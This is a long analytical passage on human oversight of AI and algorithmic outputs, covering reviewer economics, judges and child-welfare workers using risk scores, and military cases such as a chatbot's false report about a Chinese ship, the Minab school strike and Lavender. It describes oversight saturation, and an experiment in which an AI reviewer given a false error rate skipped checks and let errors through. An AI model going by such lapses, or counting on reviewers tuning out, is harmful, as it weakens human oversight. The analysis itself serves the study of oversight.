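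### When another minute of checking isn't worth it

Reviewers may also check less because they have judged, consciously or not, that more checking isn't worth the time. In a simple model, a reviewer keeps checking as long as the next minute is expected to prevent a loss worth more than a minute. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies this model to someone checking an AI's draft. In its example, finding an error, if there is one, takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten minutes, and missing it leads to ten hours of work later.

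The chance of finding an existing error in the first minute is then about 18 percent, and catching it saves 590 minutes. If 5 percent of drafts are wrong, the first minute of checking is worth

0.05 × 0.18 × 590 ≈ 5.3 minutes,

so checking pays. Each further minute is worth less, because an error that was easy to find would probably have turned up already, and after about nine minutes the reviewer should stop. If only 0.5 percent of drafts are wrong, the first minute is worth about half a minute, and the reviewer should not start. The break-even error rate is

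search time / (cost of a miss − cost of a repair) = 5/590 ≈ 0.85 percent.

It is sometimes reasonable to stop checking. If only 0.5 percent of drafts contain errors, someone who checks nothing lets errors through in 0.5 percent of drafts, which is less than the roughly 0.85 percent let through by a reviewer who follows this rule when the error rate is 5 percent. Stopping becomes a problem when a missed error harms the organisation much more than the reviewer. For example, a missed error might set the port back the equivalent of 1,000 hours of work, while the analyst who missed it feels a loss equivalent to only ten hours.

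| Share of assessments that are wrong | Checking time that suits the analyst | Checking time that suits the port |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 9 minutes | about 32 minutes |
| 0.5% | none | about 20 minutes |

Analysts may also underestimate the error rate because they rarely find errors. If eight of them share 1,000 assessments a year, 0.5 percent are wrong and they catch 80 percent of those, each finds an error about once every two years. An analyst could easily conclude that the true rate is ten times lower. In this model, even an analyst who felt the port's whole loss as their own would then check for about nine minutes instead of 20, and would miss about 17 percent of errors instead of 2 percent. Patrick Hall of George Washington University's business school says in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* that if you check something every day and "nothing's wrong, your brain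 will tune out".

The model makes some testable predictions. As the AI improves, a reviewer who knows its error rate works faster but misses about as many errors as before, until the AI is good enough to leave unchecked. Making the output easier to verify reduces both the errors and the total time, including time later lost to missed errors. A reviewer who trusts the AI too much works faster but misses more errors. Trusting it too little does less harm. In Lijo's example, underestimating the error rate tenfold can add 33.5 minutes per draft to the total time, while overestimating it tenfold adds about seven.

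Lijo tested some of this on an AI reviewer, a Claude model that checked nine figures in short briefs about company accounts. Lijo told the model to count each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so checking everything saved time on average once more than 4.5 percent of briefs were wrong. When the model knew the true error rate, it nearly always checked either nothing or all nine figures, and it switched close to the break-even point. When Lijo told it that 3 percent of briefs were wrong and the true rate was 30 percent, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 briefs and let wrong figures through in 22.5 percent of them, compared with none when it knew the true rate. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed an error, it corrected the error. Adding an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified did not help.

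Lijo states that the test provides no direct evidence about people. The AI calculated from costs it was explicitly given, which a tired analyst would not have. The nearest human evidence here is the interviews in *Looks Fine to Me*, in which people who matched their checking to the stakes also described skimming summaries and approving commands without examining them. The model also leaves out ignorance. It assumes that enough time will expose any error, but an analyst who has never heard of the ridge could spend all afternoon reading the airfield forecast and still miss the error.

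### The hours in 1,000 assessments

Reviewing 1,000 assessments at 20 minutes each takes about 333 hours. Eight analysts sharing that work over a year would each spend roughly one working week on it. If all 1,000 arrived on the same day, the port would need 42 people reading for eight hours without a break. War can produce such volumes. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

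With ten reviewers instead of 42, each assessment would get less than five minutes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for when AI systems produce more than people can review and reviewers approve by reflex. This can start long before anything fails and go unnoticed because approvals still arrive on time.

Reviewers spend more time per error caught when errors are rare. If analysts catch 80 percent of errors, full review takes the port about eight hours per error caught when 5 percent of assessments are wrong, and about 83 hours when 0.5 percent are. A manager who sees the second figure will be tempted to cut the reviewers, even if one missed error would cost more than all their salaries.

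Two AI systems can be almost equally accurate and still need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's. For 1,000 of the port's assessments, those rates would mean 131 hours of review for the first system and 99 for the second.

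### Choosing what to review

Suppose the port can spare only 100 hours a year for review. It could spend six minutes on every assessment, 20 minutes on each of 300 chosen at random, or 20 minutes on each of the 300 for which an error would do the most harm. The table assumes that 5 percent of assessments are wrong in every group, that a 20-minute review catches 80 percent of errors, and that an error in a high-stakes assessment does 50 times as much harm as an error in the rest. The row for six-minute reviews also assumes that each extra minute is worth a little less than the one before, as in Lijo's model.

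| Plan | Hours | Errors caught, out of 50 | Share of expected loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, 20 minutes each | 333 | 40 | 80% |
| All 1,000, 6 minutes each | 100 | about 19 | about 38% |
| Random 300, 20 minutes each | 100 | 12 | 24% |
| The 300 with the most at stake | 100 | 12 | 76% |

Ranking by consequence does nearly as well as full review in under a third of the time, provided the port can tell in advance where an error would cause serious harm. It should rank by what is in the harbour, such as a gas tanker, and not by the AI's own risk score. The weakness of this plan is that nobody reads 700 of the assessments. If the software started getting half of them wrong after an update, the port would not find out until accidents happened.

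Reviewing a random sample of cases is a good way to estimate how common errors are, although it is a poor way to catch them. Every month, US states draw a random sample of cases from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households buy food. Auditors go through each sampled file again and re-interview the household. The Department of Agriculture uses the results to estimate how much each state overpays and underpays.

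Showing that errors are rare enough to stop checking takes a large sample. By Lijo's rule, the number of audits needed is about three divided by the acceptable error rate, and all of them must be clean, meaning they find no errors. For a limit of 0.85 percent, that means 352 assessments, or 117 hours at 20 minutes each. Even a system that was wrong only 0.5 percent of the time would pass this test only about one time in six. Passing also proves less if auditors miss errors. If they catch 44 percent, as the teaching experts did in EduPanel, 352 clean audits show only that the true error rate is probably below about 2 percent.

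The port could combine the two plans by reading the 250 highest-stakes assessments and a random 50 of the others. Even if those 50 contained no errors, the error rate among the others could still be almost 6 percent, so the sample would reveal a sharp drop in quality but not a gradual decline.

### A simulation of food-benefit errors

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) compares ways of choosing what to review before SNAP benefits go out. From October 2027, states will have to pay part of the cost of benefits if their payment errors reach 6 percent of spending. Chohlas-Wood used records of past errors to simulate three methods: reviewing cases in order of risk, as ranked by a statistical model; checking specific discrepancies that an AI had flagged; and combining the two. Of the 27 jurisdictions at or above 6 percent, the combination brought 26 below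 it, ranking alone brought 25, and AI flags alone brought 19. Where ranking alone and the combination both got errors below 6 percent, ranking alone typically cost about seven times as much.

These results depend heavily on the simulation's assumptions about how good the reviewers are. Chohlas-Wood assumes that checking a genuine flag gets the error corrected 80 percent of the time, and that a check without a flag succeeds 50 percent of the time. If checks without a flag also succeeded 80 percent of the time, ranking alone would cost 2.8 times as much as the combination, instead of seven times as much. The AI's flags are also simulated, and four in five of them are genuine.

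Such flags could plausibly help with the rare-target problem, because most of what reaches the reviewer is wrong. But the reviewer may then miss errors that have no flag. In the main simulation, nobody searches a flagged case for other errors, and the AI can't flag income from a job the applicant never mentioned.

Chohlas-Wood also tried a lower success rate for flagged errors, 60 percent. At that rate, the combination brought 24 jurisdictions below the limit instead of 26. Even 60 percent is higher than the catch rates for doctors' messages or teaching scores. Comparing a wage with a payslip is easier than either of those tasks, so 80 percent may be realistic, but only a trial with real caseworkers can show whether it is. Chohlas-Wood recommends pilots that measure how accurately and quickly reviewers handle flags in their normal work.

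## What officials do with risk scores in courts and child-welfare agencies

Some American judges and child-welfare workers have reviewed risk scores in real cases for a decade or more. Most of these scores are far simpler than the port's two-page assessment. The Public Safety Assessment, one of the best-known tools for pretrial decisions, combines nine weighted factors about a defendant.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk assessment tools, most of it from 2010 to 2025. Six pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a common measure of accuracy, the chance that someone who went on to reoffend or miss court had a higher risk score than someone who didn't. Guessing would score 0.5. A judge with information the tool doesn't use therefore has plenty of room to improve on it, but could also easily do worse.

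### Judges who returned to old habits

After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial and whether to demand bail money. A 2011 Kentucky law made a risk score a mandatory part of that decision. Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) examined the law's effects using data on more than a million criminal cases. Judges changed how they set bail but released only a few more people, and over time they returned to their previous habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial also rose.

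*Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) gives the figures from that study. The tool recommended immediate release without bail money for 90 percent of defendants. The share judges released this way rose only slightly, to 35 percent, before falling back. Even at that peak, judges must have overridden at least 61 percent of its release recommendations.

Judges in Virginia at first relied on a risk score in sentencing but later relied on it less, according to *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026). According to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges who resisted a similar tool, many researchers assume "with no empirical basis" that officials follow scores uncritically. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

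Recommendations do sometimes change judges' decisions, however. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30 to 40 percent more common. Albright suggests this is because judges could share the blame if the defendant was arrested again. A judge might therefore follow a recommendation without finding the risk score any more convincing.

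### Why it is hard to judge an override

The Kentucky judges' overrides don't establish that they were averse to algorithms. The court's records often can't show whether a recommendation was sound, so it is often unclear whether a judge who overrode it made a mistake or caught an error.

Suppose a tool recommends releasing 100 defendants, and the judge releases 60 and detains 40. Six of the 60 miss court or are arrested again. Because the other 40 were in jail, nobody knows whether all, some or none of them would have done the same. The port has a milder version of this problem. If it closes the harbour, it will never find out whether a ship would have broken loose, but it can still measure the wind.

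Officials may also override a score for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In sentencing, Virginia's judges considered the defendant's age and other factors as well as the risk of reoffending. A judge can believe that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think a long sentence would be unjust.

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by randomly choosing which judges or cases get a recommendation. *Triage Score* (2026) uses data from a Utah trial that randomly assigned recommendations across arrested people. Comparing cases with and without recommendations can show whether the recommendations changed how many people were detained and how many offended, but it can't show whether a particular detained person would have offended.

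Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found another way to estimate the missing outcomes. They studied bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city where the assignment of judges to defendants was close to random. With invented numbers, the method works like this:

1. Take all defendants whose risk scores fall below some cutoff. The algorithm would release every one of them.
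2. Compare judges who release different shares of this group. Say that judges who release 60 percent see misconduct in 10 percent of the people they release, and judges who release 80 percent see it in 13 percent.
3. Extend the line to a judge who releases everybody. That gives 16 percent, which is an estimate of the misconduct rate if the algorithm had decided alone.
4. Find a judge whose overall release rate is the same as the algorithm's would be at that cutoff. If more than 16 percent of the people this judge releases commit misconduct, the judge's overrides have made the decisions less accurate.

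Comparing the judge and the algorithm at the same release rate matters because a strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one simply by jailing more people. Step 3 is the weak point because it requires guessing how a line continues beyond the data. Angelova and colleagues tried several other ways of extending the line and got similar results.

In one study, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of all the judges would have done better by flipping a coin. On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent.

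The study's data start in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, so it concerns an old tool in one city. But the result held up through publication in the *Review of Economic Studies*, where Angelova and colleagues report the same 90 percent. Bail judges in that city may legally consider only the risk of misconduct, so evaluating them on misconduct is fairer than evaluating Virginia's sentencing judges on reoffending.

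### What the better judges did

The successful judges were about as experienced as the others and overrode the algorithm about as often for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court could not have identified its best reviewers by their override rates. They were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, which was the one notable difference in their backgrounds.

The more accurate and less accurate judges seem to have differed mainly in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the more accurate judges attached far more importance to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the less accurate judges attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address.

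The less accurate judges also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, with no detectable change in misconduct.

### People with little to add

Green and Chen ran experiments in which reviewers had almost no outside information. In June 2018 they had 554 online workers in the United States estimate the risk that defendants would miss court or be rearrested. Each worker read 25 short profiles of real defendants and chose a risk between 0 and 100 percent, in steps of ten. Some also saw the prediction of a model that Green and Chen had built to resemble the tools in American courts.

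Each prediction earned a score of

1 − (prediction − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 otherwise. A prediction of 30 percent for somebody who stayed out of trouble therefore earned 0.91.

| Who predicted | Average score | Wrongly rated as likely to break the terms |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People who saw the model's prediction | 0.786 | 14.8% |
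| Model alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

Seeing the model's prediction helped, but people still departed from it about 59 percent of the time, and these departures tended to make their predictions worse. Only about a quarter of the people who saw the prediction outperformed the model. More confident people did slightly worse, and participants' opinions of the model's accuracy had no clear relationship to its actual accuracy on their 25 cases.

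The profiles contained the five facts that the model used, such as age and prior arrests, plus the defendant's race and gender. Participants couldn't question a defendant or call an employer, so they had almost no basis for improving on the model's predictions. They also weren't judges, and Green and Chen could use only defendants whom real judges had released, because nobody knows what the others would have done if released. The experiment is good evidence that people struggle to improve on a score by rereading its inputs, but weak evidence of how well an official with a full file would do.

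They also raised the model's estimate more often for black defendants (30 percent of predictions) than for white defendants (22 percent). They may have been counting prior convictions twice, once in the model's prediction and again in their own adjustment, and black defendants had more prior convictions on average.

*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, by Green and Chen, reports a larger experiment from March 2019 that tested different ways of presenting the prediction. The pretrial part had 1,156 participants.

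| What people saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No prediction from the model | 0.750 |
| The model's prediction | 0.774 |
| The model's prediction, after making their own | 0.782 |
| The model's prediction, and then what the defendant really did | 0.751 |
| Model alone | 0.803 |

People did best when they made their own prediction before seeing the model's, though the advantage was small. Much of it came from practice. Their initial predictions for each case already averaged 0.772, and seem to have improved because they had seen the model's predictions for earlier cases. Predicting first also greatly reduced the difference in how people treated black and white defendants. Explaining the model's prediction made no significant difference to accuracy.

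Feedback on outcomes eliminated nearly all the benefit of having the model, which is surprising because people so often recommend feedback. A defendant either breaks the terms of release or doesn't, so after seeing the first outcome, many participants began to predict 0 or 100 percent, as if a correct estimate of 30 percent had been wrong. Planted errors avoid this problem because each one has a definite answer.

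No group relied more on the model's pretrial predictions when they were more accurate, and some groups relied on them less. Green and Chen point out that courts assume people do rely more on better predictions. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court required a notice about the limitations of COMPAS, a commercial risk score, and told courts to exercise discretion. These measures help only if judges can tell when a score is wrong.

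### A fault at a child-welfare hotline

Some of the best evidence that officials can do this comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Workers at the county's hotline take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which ones to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used administrative records to produce a score from 1 to 20. The tool estimated the risk that a child would be placed outside the home or that somebody would call about the child again. If the placement score was 18 or higher, the screen labelled an investigation as mandatory, and a worker who disagreed needed a supervisor's approval.

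The county later discovered that some database queries had returned zeros instead of real values, so the tool had sometimes shown the wrong score. Most of the errors were small, but some were large enough to add or remove the mandatory label.

A fault in the tool showed call workers false scores about real children, which no researcher could ethically have done as an experiment. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with the scores the tool should have shown, using calls up to December 2017. Workers were not simply following the screen, because among calls with the same displayed score, the share they investigated differed depending on whether that score was right.

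| Score on the screen | What the score should have been | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 15 | Higher | almost 60% |
| 11 to 15 | The same or lower | about 30% |
| Mandatory investigation | All such calls | 66% |
| Mandatory investigation | Not mandatory | 57% |

The county investigated calls that should have carried the mandatory label about as often when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low as when the label appeared. The outcomes of the investigations suggest that the workers were right to worry. Among families investigated after a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15 percent of the others.

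The workers did respond to the tool, shifting their attention towards families with higher scores. Before it arrived, they investigated 58 percent of the calls that would have qualified for the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71 percent of such calls. They investigated about 45 percent of all calls in both periods.

None of these figures is a catch rate, because a worker, like the radiology residents who saw wrong estimates of cancer risk, could reach the right decision from the file without noticing that the score was wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues also compared wrong scores with corrected scores, which are only estimates. Outcomes were again missing for some people because nobody visited families when workers screened out the calls about them.

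The corrections were also mostly to scores that were too low. Workers showed no such clear pattern with scores that were too high, except near the top of the scale. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe an earlier Maryland study that found a different bias. Judges tended to discount sentencing recommendations that were mistakenly high, but were more likely to follow mistakenly low ones for violent offences. Reviewers may be best at catching errors that go against what they were already inclined to do.

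### Why the call workers did better than most judges

De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the result largely to what the workers had besides the score. The workers heard the call and had time to check the administrative records the tool drew on, which contained the correct values. They could disagree with the tool, though for the highest scores this required a supervisor. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. The study can't separate these influences, because all were present at once. It also doesn't establish whether people hired later, who had always worked with a score, would do as well.

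Information and authority can't be the whole explanation. The bail judges had information the algorithm lacked and could override it without approval, yet most of them made worse decisions than the algorithm when they did.

| Reviewers | What they had beyond the score's inputs | How they compared with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Call workers (De-Arteaga and colleagues) | The call and the correct records | Their decisions matched the corrected score better than the displayed one |
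| The best tenth of bail judges (Angelova and colleagues) | Case details, used selectively | Better |
| The other bail judges | Case details, with more weight on race and vivid events | Worse |
| Online workers (Green and Chen) | Race and gender | Worse |

I think the kind of error explains much of the difference.

The Allegheny fault wrongly set values to zero, which mattered only when the true value wasn't zero, so it mostly hid facts that a call worker could find by opening the file. Most of the judges' overrides, by contrast, were attempts to predict a person's behaviour better than a formula could, and a file doesn't record what someone will do. The call workers were also measured differently from the judges, against a corrected score, and might have looked less impressive if measured by later harm to children.

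A port analyst who notices that the forecast is for the airfield is doing much the same task as the call workers, while one who changes a 30 percent chance of dangerous gusts to 50 percent on a hunch is acting more like the judges. The port could let analysts correct facts freely, but ask for a written reason and record the results whenever they replace an estimate with their own.

The call workers made better decisions about individual families but missed the fault, which went on producing wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have detected it if the screen had shown the values behind each score, though they might also have trusted those values and stopped opening the files.

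## What happened when militaries acted on AI-assisted assessments

The call workers in Allegheny County could disregard a wrong score because they could open the correct records. People who check wartime assessments often can't see the underlying records and may not know that a better record exists.

Some of the military cases involve targets or radar tracks instead of written assessments. But "this building is a naval facility" and "this aircraft is a threat" are also claims that somebody is supposed to check before acting. As with written assessments, the questions are who could have caught the error and what information they had.

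### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed for CNN in September that the report was false. Their account, which relies on four unnamed people familiar with the episode, can be pieced together from the outlets that retold it:

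1. An analyst at Special Operations Command had intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. It came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii, according to ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026).
2. The analyst put a question about it to a chatbot, which combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.
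4. Commanders prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel got ready to board, and military aircraft took off.
5. Shortly before the boarding, officials looked into the report, discovered the chatbot's role and its mistake, and called off the operation.

According to the passage of CNN's story quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), officials "dug deeper into the report", although some retellings credit the analyst with finding the error.

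The analyst was in the best position to catch the mistake early, having both the manifest intelligence and the knowledge that a chatbot had interpreted it. The people who received the report apparently didn't know about the chatbot. Schuler notes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026) that the familiar format made the report look like a conventional intelligence product. A commander who sees that format may reasonably assume that an analyst has already weighed the sources.

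CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, so outsiders can't tell how difficult the error was to find. An analyst could have found it in a minute by checking the manifest if that listed tractor parts and the chatbot invented a centrifuge, but might have needed a specialist if the manifest listed a metal with both civilian and nuclear uses. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls the mistake a hallucination, meaning that the chatbot made something up, but a misreading of real data would also fit CNN's description.

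It is also unclear what prompted the officials to check. If they check routinely before every boarding, this is some evidence that the military's review works, although it came late, but if someone just happened to have a doubt, the ship escaped by luck. It is also unknown how many people had already read and accepted the report, and whether the chatbot was commercial or government-made. ynet reports that a former senior official told CNN the government's own tools are not necessarily fundamentally different from commercial ones.

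One of CNN's sources said that the report "almost started a war", which is that person's guess about how China would have reacted. But even if the boarding had been peaceful, armed sailors would have searched a foreign ship for something that wasn't there.

The case supports both trust and distrust of human review, because humans stopped the operation but also wrote, circulated and acted on the report. A single case can't show how often officials would catch such an error. It does show that a false AI finding can pass through several people and be caught only when aircraft are in the air and one check remains.

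### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and put the death toll at 157, including 123 children. A separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died, but did not present this as a final count. By September, the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility. That month, The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reported that the military had tightened its procedures and was using more AI to verify intelligence.

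The building had once been part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and US records still listed it as a military site. In 2019, an American analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. But that tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on reporting by the Los Angeles Times. Staff later reviewed the site several times, but nobody updated the entry.

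The target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. So an analyst could notice that a military building had become a school and still have no effect on the target list.

US targeting procedure includes a step called target vetting that might have caught this. Vetting checks whether the intelligence about a target is accurate, such as whether a building matches its description in the file. Target validation, a separate step, checks whether striking the target would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law and the rules of engagement. A lawyer can validate a target correctly and still approve a strike on a school if the file describes it as a naval facility. Similarly, the port's analyst could apply the 20 percent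 limit correctly to a forecast for the wrong place.

Vetting is optional, though a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a campaign. Central Command, which ran the war, reviewed targets beforehand, but it is unclear whether anyone started the vetting process for this one. Either a commander chose to skip it, or the vetting failed, perhaps because the people doing it consulted the same database.

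There were other chances to notice, as the following table sets out.

| Who could have caught the error | What they had or could have had | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst in 2019 | Signs that the site had changed | Noticed, but the note never reached the target database |
| Staff who reviewed the database entry | Satellite images; possibly the 2019 note, if they searched the other tool | Left the entry unchanged |
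| Vetting staff | Authority to question the intelligence | Unclear whether anyone asked them |
| Civilian-harm specialists | Expertise in spotting schools, clinics and homes | Did not assess the site |
| Reviewers just before the strike | The target file, and the option of a computer comparison of images | Unclear whether anyone requested the comparison |

The specialists may have been absent because Central Command had cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in Russian in *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026). The remaining person could hardly have examined every target in a campaign that struck more than 1,000 in a day.

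Old data alone may not explain the mistake. The New York Times reported that the satellite images used were seven years old, according to The Decoder. But Bloomberg reported that images had shown changes at the site for almost ten years, including new walls and entrances that separated the school from the compound. If both figures are right, even the seven-year-old images probably showed some of these changes. To notice them, a reviewer would still have had to compare the images with earlier ones, or look at the building without assuming that the file was correct.

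### What part AI played

The software company Palantir built Maven Smart System, which combines military data and helps staff choose and prioritise targets. The Decoder reports that the system included Anthropic's language model Claude and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Two accounts differ about what this had to do with the school.

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They told Semafor that the compound was probably on a list people had compiled over decades, and that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Human analysts had either missed the changes in the images and the public information about the school, or failed to add this information to the database. Reuters had found the school in Iranian business listings. Reviewers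 would have looked at the target again 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but the outdated file gave them little reason to doubt the target.

Bloomberg later reported a larger role for the software, citing people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. They said Maven took in the site with its outdated military label and included it among its recommendations for the first day. EconoTimes adds that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes.

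In both accounts, the false label came from people and was there before Maven used it. The accounts differ on whether Maven then helped pass it to a missile crew. Bloomberg's sources had six more months and, apparently, the review itself to draw on, so their account of Maven's recommendation probably deserves more weight. But all these sources are anonymous, and people inside a military command may prefer to blame a contractor's software, while others may prefer to blame a clerk. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike.

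Albergotti also argues that AI would be unlikely to make this kind of error because it can process far more images and records than people can. That may be true of a system told to look for contradictions. But according to Bloomberg, an AI system did process the record and passed the error on.

Some staff expected Maven, which draws on more than 150 data sources, to reveal outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself, according to Калинин. This detail in Bloomberg's account may matter more than the recommendation. If so, staff took the absence of a warning to mean that the intelligence was sound, which is an error of omission. Palantir thought checking was the military's job and some of the military thought it was Maven's, so each person could have believed that the checking was happening elsewhere.

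David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, and nobody has seriously disputed this. Bloomberg described Maven as informing a human decision, not making one. The decision at Minab would therefore have satisfied a rule that only requires a human to decide.

### What the law requires people to check

In November, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) examined the available evidence in *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* to determine whether the strike violated international humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians in war. The UN mission had already found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of "making a civilian object the object of ...".

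The main treaty rule on checking targets is in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires attackers to "do everything feasible" to verify that a target is not civilian and, when in doubt, to presume that a school is civilian. The United States has not joined the protocol, but since 2023 the Pentagon's law of war manual has required commanders to presume that a building is protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

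A presumption that applies only in cases of doubt has little effect if the database gives attackers no reason for doubt. The duty to verify is more demanding because it depends on what attackers could feasibly have found out as well as on what was in the file. Staff planning to hit a fixed building on the first day of a war, on a date their own side has chosen, can probably search Iranian business listings, although a pilot under fire can't. Criminal guilt is harder to establish than a breach of this duty because it usually requires intent, and lawyers disagree about how reckless a mistake must be to be criminal.

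Orenstein argued in *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) that the law of armed conflict requires taking the strike seriously in order to learn and reform. The military opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. But in July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that leaders had held off on ordering the standard review of the intelligence. In late October the Pentagon still had not published its findings. Until it does, outsiders cannot say with confidence whether vetting took place or what the last reviewers saw.

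### Maven's first years

Maven was in use long before Minab. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes a 2019 strike near the Syrian village of Barisha, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Most US surveillance was focused on Baghdadi's compound. Maven's image-recognition software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press.

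The software correctly detected a vehicle, but somebody then had to judge whether the people in it were a threat, which the detection didn't show. Without the software, the vehicle might have driven past unnoticed. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review, so it isn't known what information the commander had or how long they had to consider it.

Shabibi also found that civilian harm in Somalia increased after the US military introduced Maven there in December 2017. The Intercept published its version of the article under the headline *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), with the more cautious statement beneath it that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

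A before-and-after comparison supports the cautious statement better than it supports blaming Maven. The number of strikes that used Maven is classified, so outsiders can't compare strikes that used it with strikes that didn't. President Trump had also loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017. US Africa Command reported 35 strikes there in 2017 and 63 in 2019, so total civilian harm would have risen by 80 percent even if the harm per strike had stayed the same. Deaths per strike would be a better measure, but it would still mix the software's effect with that of the looser rules.

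The finding still matters because advocates of military AI often claim that it makes strikes more precise. If Maven had greatly reduced civilian harm in Somalia, one might have expected some sign of it, though the other changes could easily have hidden a smaller benefit.

### Twenty seconds per name

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on an Israeli system called Lavender, citing six unnamed intelligence officers. By their account, it scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants, and early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 of them as suspected militants. A check of several hundred names had found it right about 90 percent of the time. The officers then had permission to adopt its lists, and one said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly confirming that the target was a man.

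If that account is accurate, the review had almost no chance of finding most errors. Confirming that somebody is male can reveal that the system has picked out a militant's wife, but not that the man is a civil defence worker or has the same name as a fighter. Checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, and more than 12,000 hours at the 20 minutes the port allows for a storm assessment. The officers may have been capable of a proper check if they had been given enough time.

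The Israeli military denies the central claim. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that the system in question is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The dispute is partly about labels, since software that cross-references sources could also produce a ranking. Without records of what analysts opened and for how long, outsiders can't tell whether they examined the targets independently.

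### Patriot crews in 2003

Militaries had similar trouble with older, rule-based software. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft: a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot.

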